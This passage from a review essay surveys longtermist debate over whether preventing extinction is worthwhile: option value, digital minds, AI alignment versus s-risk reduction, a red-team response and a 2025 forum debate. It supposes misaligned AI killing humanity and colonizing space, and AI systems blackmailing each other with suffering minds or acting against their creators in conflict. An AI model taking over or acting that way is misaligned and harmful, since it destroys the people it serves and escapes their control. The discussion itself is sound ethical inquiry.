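That is compatible with the claim in the 2018 essay's title, which the table could not refute anyway because it scores human expansion, not efforts to prevent extinction. The table therefore leaves out the side benefits of those efforts, and it treats what would happen without humans as one of 23 scores instead of subtracting it.

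Anthis's argument bears more directly on the essay's closing advice to longtermist funders. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought it easier to prevent an event this century than to influence the far future in other ways, since better values today might not last. Anthis argues that quality risks can be urgent too, because early choices about advanced AI may lock in particular values. Anthis adds that even a temporary change can have lasting effects. For example, a peace deal between great powers could collapse within a decade and still improve the long-term future in expectation.

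### How commenters changed the scores

One forum commenter put new scores into the spreadsheet and got a fairly optimistic result. The commenter argued that historical harms and progress should both count for less because the future will be very different from the past. The commenter also thought that most historical harms happened because the victims lacked power, so the table was counting the same thing under two headings. Cooperation deserved more weight, the commenter argued, because altruists could bargain with others to reduce suffering, using ever better tools for coordination. The result was especially positive with doubling, which the commenter preferred because a few features of the future could matter far more than the rest.

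Anthis agreed that such bargaining is important and that the future may be very unlike the past. But Anthis thought some history was still informative, such as how humans treat insects, which are so different from humans in ability and understanding. Anthis also doubted that powerlessness explained most historical harms, since broader moral concern or better cooperation could have prevented many of them. The commenter replied that the table already scored those factors separately. Anthis then explained the method of dividing evidence, and the commenter said the new scores were meant to do roughly the same thing.

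They also disagreed about digital minds. Anthis had given digital minds a negative score, partly because others could easily copy them, intrude on them or put them to work, and because minds running inside other minds might be neglected. The commenter thought copying just makes minds more numerous, which is bad only if their lives are already bad. Anthis answered that people may ignore the interests of minds very different from their own, much as they exploit animals despite good evidence that animals are conscious. The commenter then accepted a mildly negative score.

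The commenter also pointed out that adding scores misses how the arguments interact. Cooperation, for instance, might both create good things and prevent bad ones. Anthis accepted the point.

Another person who scored the table had leaned weakly positive when comparing only good intentions with historical harms, but became less optimistic after considering the other arguments and ended up close to zero overall. At a meetup where Anthis presented the work, the average total was around −10. Because the scores vary this much, the table is more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the value of the future.

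Two other comments bear directly on the 2018 essay. One came from a writer whose earlier post Anthis cites, and who had become more worried that suffering might be useful. For example, the most efficient paperclip maximizer might be one that feels sad about the lack of paperclips. If so, even an agent indifferent to our values could contain a great deal of suffering.

The other comment challenged the essay's claim that colonization by someone else would be worse. If aliens would settle our region of space anyway, and humanity is a typical space-colonizing civilization, there is no reason to expect humans to do a better job, so preventing extinction would gain nothing. The one good reply the commenter had heard was that such aliens probably won't exist within reach.

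### How many people had considered the question

Anthis raised the topic with longtermist effective altruists and guesses that over 90% of them had never considered it before. A commenter was surprised and estimated that perhaps 70% of the AI risk researchers they had talked to were somewhat familiar with the idea that the future might be bad even if humanity survives. The commenter described this sample as a few dozen people at most, many of them connected, and agreed that people tend to avoid the question or leave it to future generations.

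Anthis replied that the topic had become more common in recent years and that many of the people Anthis spoke to were machine learning researchers who worked on AI safety but not on setting priorities. The two estimates also measure different things, because someone can be familiar with an idea without having thought it through. Both are anecdotes, and neither shows how many longtermists had examined the assumption.

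### The dispute over option value

According to the option value argument, humanity should survive so that better-informed descendants can decide whether to colonize space. The argument appeals to people who have no idea whether the future will be good, because extinction can't be undone. Anthis rejects it, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already judged it weak in their 2018 essay.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that survival creates this kind of option value only if future people make a better decision than we could and then act on it. These people will probably know more and reason better than we do. But they will also need good values, enough unselfishness to resist economic pressure to expand, and enough coordination to stop every group that wants to leave. They must reach a fairly high standard on all of these at once, so modest progress isn't enough.

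People who met that standard would probably also colonize space in a fairly good way, so there would be little harm to prevent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, and those agents would not choose to stop.

For illustration, suppose wise and capable people run half of all possible futures, and colonization would turn out badly in 2% of those. Careless or hostile agents run the other half, and 50% of those turn out badly. If each bad future is worth −10, the ability to stop saves:

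0.5 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.1

The expected harm that nobody stops is much larger:

0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modeled option value, estimating it at 0.07 when the value of the future had a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units. If that range describes a bell curve centered on zero, descendants who always chose correctly would add about 0.22, so 0.07 is roughly a third of the maximum. Cosmic rescue avoids the central problem with option value, because good agents could relieve suffering that already exists even if their own colonization needed no correction.

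Rozendal (2019) also argues that option value is small in a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*. Rozendal later shared the relevant section as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, noting that Brauner and Grosse-Holz had made such arguments before. In it, Rozendal responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that uncertainty about our ultimate aims gives us a strong reason to preserve humanity's ability to recognize value and steer toward it.

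Rozendal explains that keeping something has high option value if we might need it later, if losing it is irreversible, and if we will be able to make a better-informed choice in the future. Human civilization seems to meet the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. A future humanity would need both the ability and the motivation to change course, and if it had both, it would probably be heading for a good future anyway. Rozendal allows for rare exceptions but adds that someone could also misuse the option by ending humanity when its prospects were excellent.

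Even so, Rozendal does not reject work against extinction. Rozendal argues that such work could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because it also prevents recoverable catastrophes, a point also made in part 3 of the 2018 essay.

Anthis objects to the option-value argument on the grounds that options are valuable only if the people who control them use them well. Effective altruists have little control over humanity's choices and may have even less in the future. Anthis also argues that it is circular to assume our descendants will choose well, because pessimists dispute exactly that. Anthis allows exceptions for people who expect a decisive period very soon, since they might still influence it, and for people who are pessimistic because of aliens or evolution but still trust human decisions.

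The other objection is that survival can also close off options. Humanity has no easy "off switch", especially once it has sent self-replicating probes into space. Longtermists could not simply reduce extinction risk in the 2020s and raise it again in the 2030s if research showed that the future would be bad. Anthis concedes that surviving civilizations can develop in more ways than extinct ones, which favors survival for anyone who wants to keep many possibilities open.

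The charge of circularity goes slightly too far. Option value requires only that our descendants sometimes avoid a mistake we would have made, and even someone who is pessimistic overall can believe that. But this supports only a small option value, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz had estimated.

One commenter thought Anthis had given option value too little weight. The commenter argued that dismissing it requires showing that people today can decide at least as well as people at any point in the future. They added that our models of the future rest on many uncertain assumptions and that later generations will have more information. In their view, giving option value no weight would imply that prediction, science and philosophy are worthless too. The commenter called this a "fanatical" case for option value, which only the loss of other opportunities could outweigh.

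The commenter is right that future people will probably know more, but knowledge is only one of the requirements. The relevant comparison is between people today and whoever will hold power when the decision comes, who may not be the wisest people of their time. Rejecting the argument also doesn't make learning worthless, since option value can be small without being zero.

A later forum post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz at length to support the same objection. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who had commented on a draft of the 2018 essay. Gloor gives option value somewhat more weight, partly because our descendants might make discoveries that change which risks matter most. But he doesn't think option value makes reducing extinction risk the top priority for someone who gives only a little credence to views that favor creating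 happiness.

One reader of the post went further than Brauner and Grosse-Holz, arguing that even thoughtful humans in full control might create a terrible future, because they might endorse harsh retribution or accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits. If so, good reflection and coordination would not be enough to make the option valuable. Another reader asked for a narrower title, since the post criticizes only the option value of preventing extinction, not the general practice of keeping options open.

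In another forum discussion, someone defended survival as a way to preserve humanity's ability to correct its mistakes. A commenter replied that this still assumes the ability will eventually lead to more welfare, and that global priorities researchers, including some who work to reduce existential risk, already knew the argument and considered it bad. This is one person's impression of the field, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz fit it.

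## The essay in the choice between AI extinction risk and s-risk reduction, 2022 to 2026

An AI that killed every human might go on to colonize space, whereas a pandemic that did so would leave Earth to other animals, and space might stay empty. Someone deciding whether to work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) therefore has to compare space colonization under human control with space colonization under an AI's control.

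### What the 2018 essay says about AI

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, would probably colonize space if it destroyed humanity. It might create many digital minds to serve its purposes, and if it cared only about things that don't matter to us, it would probably ignore how those minds felt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that colonization guided by human values would be better than this on nearly all moral views, which gives people who are pessimistic about the future another reason to support alignment.

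AI also affects DiGiovanni's condition that other colonizers must be more than 1/p times as bad as humans, where p is the chance that they colonize space. An AI that had just destroyed humanity would already be here, so p might be close to 1. The AI would then meet the condition even if it were only slightly worse than humans.

DiGiovanni doubts that unaligned AI would cause more suffering than humans would, and thinks it plausible, "though very tentatively so," that it would cause slightly less. Suppose human colonization has a badness of 100 and AI colonization a badness of 95. Preventing an AI takeover then adds 5 units of badness. If human extinction in a pandemic left a 30% chance of colonizers as bad as humans, the expected badness after extinction would be 30, so preventing it would add 70. Even if DiGiovanni's guess is right, then, alignment work is much closer to neutral for a pessimist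 than pandemic work is, and a modest side benefit could make it worthwhile.

A footnote in the essay gives DiGiovanni some support. In it, Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that an AI's values might differ so much from ours that its colonization would often look nearly neutral to us. They reply that pessimists would still find it worse than an empty universe. That makes extinction look less attractive, but judging the value of alignment work requires comparing AI colonization with human colonization, and a pessimist might well prefer a nearly neutral future to a bad human one.

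The essay's definitions make this comparison harder to follow. In part 1, Brauner and Grosse-Holz count colonization by a runaway AI as "(post-)human" because it originates from a human civilization, but in part 2 they treat it as an alternative to human colonization. The first approach makes sense for pandemics, because survivors could still lose control of an AI later, and the value of their survival should include that possibility. The second makes sense for alignment work, which is meant to prevent a runaway AI.

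Another footnote is about whether humans are unusually likely to build an uncontrolled AI. If humans coordinate worse than, say, a civilization of intelligent ants, the ants might be better colonizers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz set this argument aside because it requires very specific judgments that are probably not robust.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also concede that their argument about recoverable catastrophes doesn't cover AI, because they expect misaligned AI to be more likely to cause complete extinction. Alignment work therefore gets no support from this argument, which Brauner ranked second among the essay's stronger ones. Preventing a war or pandemic could also reduce the risk from AI, because the survivors might develop AI in an arms race.

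This is why the essay's final verdict, "robustly positive," appears under a heading about non-AI causes. Yet Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the most skeptical reader they can imagine would probably see AI work as positive and other targeted work as roughly neutral. Gloor, the suffering-focused commenter they quote, likewise called extinction work unpromising, except for AI alignment.

### Conflict between AI systems

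A different danger in a future with several powerful AI systems is that an indifferent agent might blackmail an altruistic one by creating minds that suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this possibility in a footnote, but they expect such schemes to use few resources. They expect powerful agents to cooperate because compromise usually benefits everyone.

DiGiovanni is less confident, and cites a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks. Game theory offers several explanations of how rational agents can miss out on large gains from trade. A commenter on DiGiovanni's critique added that, as conflicts escalate, AI systems built by compassionate humans might end up doing the opposite of what those humans want. If so, alignment could reduce suffering caused by indifference but also give a hostile AI something to threaten. Neither side estimates which effect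 is larger.

### Anthis's case for moral circle expansion

Anthis argued in a 2018 forum post that longtermists should put moral circle expansion ahead of reducing extinction risk through AI alignment. A short note accompanying the 2022 essay compared the two again, using three criteria that effective altruists often apply to causes.

The first is importance, the good that would result from solving the whole problem. In this sense, preventing extinction has no importance if the expected value of human expansion is zero, and negative importance if that value is negative. Improving the quality of the future covers the whole range from the worst outcome to the best. If the best future is worth 100, the worst −100 and the average 5, ending extinction risk gains at most 5 over an empty universe, whereas replacing the worst future with the best gains 200. Nobody can achieve that whole gain, however,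 and Anthis acknowledges that one could define the problem more narrowly, which would make it less important but easier to solve.

Anthis finds tractability, or how much progress extra work can achieve, the hardest criterion to judge. One route to reducing extinction risk is to prove mathematical results about intelligent agents, use them to design AI that does what people tell it, and persuade the companies building advanced AI to adopt the design. Work on the quality of the future would focus more on which values the AI receives. A common objection is that changes in values fade. Anthis replies that a change is futile only if it provokes an equal and opposite reaction, and that some changes instead lead to further change in the same direction.

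Anthis's case is strongest on neglectedness, the third criterion, because far more longtermists work on reducing extinction risk than on improving the quality of the future. But Anthis adds that many people outside the movement also try to change society's values, and that a field with very few workers might achieve less per person than a slightly larger one.

A commenter asked for a direct comparison of interventions, but this framework compares two broad categories, while a funder has to choose between particular projects. Anthis thinks the top priorities in both categories may largely overlap at this stage. For example, research on how to control AI could serve either aim.

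Later in 2022, Anthis saw another reason for pessimism in the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major funder of effective altruism. Anthis thought the collapse should trouble people who were optimistic because they expected capable altruists to steer the future after advanced AI arrived. The 2018 essay rests on a similar assumption, that deliberate good will outweigh careless harm. But one company's failure is weak evidence about the far future, and Anthis noted that advanced AI might remove the biases and shortcuts that cause such failures.

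### The red-team response

Pilz and four colleagues wrote their July 2022 response as a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in a position, for a competition run by Training for Good. They committed to criticizing the essay's claim before doing much research, but said they had tried not to make arguments they believed to be wrong.

According to one section, the value of preventing extinction depends on what causes it. If only humans die, wild animals keep suffering and another species might replace us. If an AI without consciousness ends all life, the suffering on Earth ends too, which might be better on some suffering-focused views than humans spreading suffering through the galaxy. Humans might also build a misaligned AI that runs simulations full of suffering, and going extinct before that could be less bad.

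The same section nevertheless ends in favor of survival. Its author thinks that the most extreme futures dominate the expected value, and that an AI is far more likely to optimize for good things than for bad ones. This is close to the 2018 essay's argument. The author's main doubt is that humans may be more likely than the average species to create misaligned AI, which resembles the footnote about intelligent ants.

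In another section of the response, the author rejects the idea that enough happiness can justify any suffering. The author would refuse a week of the worst possible torture in exchange for any amount of happiness, and thinks a perfectly rational, self-interested being would do the same. On this view, the happiness needed to offset suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches some level, and beyond that level no amount is enough. The author also argues that successful alignment wouldn't guarantee a good future, because a rogue state might build an AI that does exactly what the state wants and use it to make an authoritarian dystopia permanent.

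Each of the five also stated how confident they were that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. Three gave single figures of 50%, 55% (assuming classical utilitarianism) and 85%. A fourth gave 95% for extinction risk from AI and 75% for other causes. The fifth gave 30% for pressing a button that reduces extinction risk and changes nothing else, but 75% for actual efforts to reduce it, taken together.

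The fifth author's higher figure came mostly from AI alignment, which the author thought would also reduce s-risks. Work against pandemics would probably help to prevent social collapse as well. Efforts against asteroids or supervolcanoes have fewer such benefits, and the author thought they might be a poor use of resources or even harmful. Treating the two credences as independent, the author calculated the chance that the button is bad while real efforts are good:

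0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%

The credences are probably not independent, because real efforts are more likely to be good if the button is good. If real efforts are good whenever the button is, the figure falls to 75% − 30% = 45%, so the combination is still quite likely.

None of the five authors put the practical claim below 50%, so their credences support the essay more than their assignment would suggest. But these credences are weak evidence, because the authors had little background in the subject and many had first encountered it within the previous month. The fifth author's split is more useful than the numbers because it separates the value of survival from the value of efforts to ensure it, as Brauner had done in the forum comments, and shows how much the value of those efforts can depend on AI.

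A commenter on the response listed several bad encounters with aliens that human survival would make possible. In one, humans create something that kills every alien civilization. Preventing pandemics or nuclear war would make this outcome more likely by helping humans survive, while reducing the risk from AI would make it less likely.

The response at first credited the 2018 essay to Brauner alone. A commenter asked for Grosse-Holz to be added and said that leaving out the female co-author was especially bad in a community that struggles with gender diversity. The authors apologized and corrected the post.

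### The 2025 debate

The EA Forum held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) from March 17 to 23 on the choice between survival and quality. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) invited users to place their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and explain their positions. The statement under debate was that preventing "our extinction" is a better thing to work on, "on the margin," than improving the futures in which we survive. "On the margin" meant that users should consider where one more talented person or funder would do the most good.

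Unlike the red-team response, the exchanges described below don't cite the 2018 essay, though they take up its question and several of its arguments. They also share its problem with definitions. Footnotes in the forum's *Discussion Thread* (2025) defined "our" extinction as the extinction of all intelligent life originating on Earth, including digital minds. An AI could therefore kill every human without causing extinction in this sense. One voter ignored the footnote, thinking it completely changed the statement's meaning.

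The organizers also held a written discussion with invited guests, Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. There Tremlett explained that a world of AI systems without consciousness should still count as extinction. But applying that rule requires knowing which systems are conscious, and participants' estimates of the risk varied enormously with what they counted:

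- A user named finm put the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth this century at well below 1%, since AI survivors would count as life.
- William MacAskill gave perhaps 1% to 5% for reaching a point of no return this century, after which no technologically capable species would ever evolve again on Earth.
- Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to AI development, gave about 90% for a misaligned superintelligence destroying the biosphere this century unless governments enforce such a halt. Colbourn thought the AI itself probably wouldn't matter morally.

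The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the most important case, because a technological culture like ours would be unlikely to evolve again. If that is right, p is small for non-AI extinction, at least for successors from Earth, which weakens the 2018 essay's argument that pessimists should fear whoever replaces us.

Mogensen's main argument for working on extinction was that extinction is permanent, while better values or institutions may not last. Several voters agreed. MacAskill replied that this century is more likely to bring lock-in (arrangements that become practically permanent) than extinction. For example, AI could enforce a government's rules indefinitely or keep its rulers alive. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made the same argument as Mogensen when they recommended extinction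 work to funders in 2018, so their recommendation is also weaker if lock-in is near.

MacAskill expected society to spend heavily on survival once the dangers became obvious, whereas hardly anyone works on making a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future even if it kills us all. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or more than $1 trillion across the country. Other participants doubted that a figure designed for small policy decisions could measure the value of avoiding extinction. It also seems a poor guide to actual spending, and MacAskill did not expect governments to spend that much.

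MacAskill also pointed out that work on AI takeover had looked almost hopeless a decade earlier, and that research and new organizations had since made it tractable. Voters who favored extinction work often thought improving the future was more important but too hard. One would have reconsidered if someone could name a future-focused project from 20 years earlier that still mattered.

Longtermists also disagreed about how much better a future could be than a merely good one. MacAskill imagined a happy, peaceful civilization that stays in our solar system for five billion years. If value grows in proportion to resources, this future would achieve less than 10⁻²² of the possible value, because about 10²² stars are within reach. Survival alone would then secure very little of that value, and improving the future would matter far more. If value levels off instead, a good civilization in one solar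 system might already be close to the best possible future.

MacAskill is uncomfortable with strict proportionality. It favors a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a civilization 20 times as large over certain survival at the original size, because the gamble's expected value is twice as high (0.1 × 20 = 2). Brauner and Grosse-Holz add up welfare without a ceiling for much of their essay, so their own method favors improving the future, at least if someone can do it.

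**Whether new happy people make the world better.** Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, saw no benefit in creating people for their own sake. In his view, preventing extinction mainly helps the billions who would otherwise die, while improving the future could help astronomically more. Mogensen answered with an argument against the view that adding happy people is neutral. The numbers show each person's welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

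| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person 2 | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Person 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 4 | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C contain the same number of people at the same levels of welfare, so they seem equally good. C and D contain the same people, and Mogensen judged D better because its total was higher. Both totals are actually 9, but the argument still works if D is only as good as C. If B is better than A, then D must be too. But D differs from A only by adding a happy person, and adding a happy person is supposed to be neutral. Someone who accepts neutrality must therefore deny that B is better than A, even though B replaces a miserable life with two good ones, and Mogensen called this denial absurd.

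Gloor replied that the ranking of C and D depends on whether the people in them already exist, and that before anyone exists, either choice is defensible. St Jules found the example "pretty compelling" as a challenge to a single overall ranking of outcomes, but thought ethics could do without one.

**How digital minds would fare.** In the discussion thread, two users debated whether digital minds made for work would have good lives by default, a question Brauner and Grosse-Holz had left open. One feared they would resemble farmed animals or slaves, whose owners cause suffering as a by-product of using them. The other thought the comparison misleading because farmed animals and slaves are badly suited to their conditions, whereas engineers could design machines that enjoy their work. The first user answered that productive machines need not be happy, and that people may not know whether a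 machine is conscious. The second agreed that people might create sentient machines by accident but still expected happy ones to be more common. That expectation depends on designers being able to recognize suffering and wanting to prevent it.

In the symposium, one participant argued that a global moratorium on superintelligent AI would reduce both extinction risk and s-risks. Another worried that a pause would give more groups time to catch up, leading to several competing AI systems and more conflict between them. The first replied that a proper moratorium would also make the research taboo. They also disagreed about whether s-risks would be much larger if AI controlled the future than if humans did. The first participant thought so, because superintelligent AI would be far more powerful than humanity. That difference would shrink if the humans in control had superintelligent AI of their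 own.

### After the debate

Simon Knutsson discussed the trade-off in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), a journal article published shortly before the debate week. Knutsson considers extinction and s-risks together because reducing one risk can increase another, and because work on one uses resources that could go to others. Knutsson doesn't assume any particular moral theory, whereas Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge actions by their consequences.

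Some forum users thought the debate had little practical use. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva objected that few interventions clearly serve only one of the two aims, and that arguing publicly about whether to prioritize preventing extinction could alienate potential allies. The first objection is strongest for AI, where several voters thought that alignment work both prevents extinction and improves the futures in which people survive. They could therefore agree about what to fund while voting on opposite sides.

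Tremlett (2026) opened a vote on the forum's next debate in January, in *Vote on our next debate week*, and the organizers then planned the debate for March. A draft of the debate statement, in *Help me refine the Forum's choice debate topic* (2026), was that a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, "also go well for other sentient beings." Anthis's case for moral circle expansion depends on doubting this claim, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz's optimism about powerless beings requires that those who control the future care at least somewhat about those beings' welfare.
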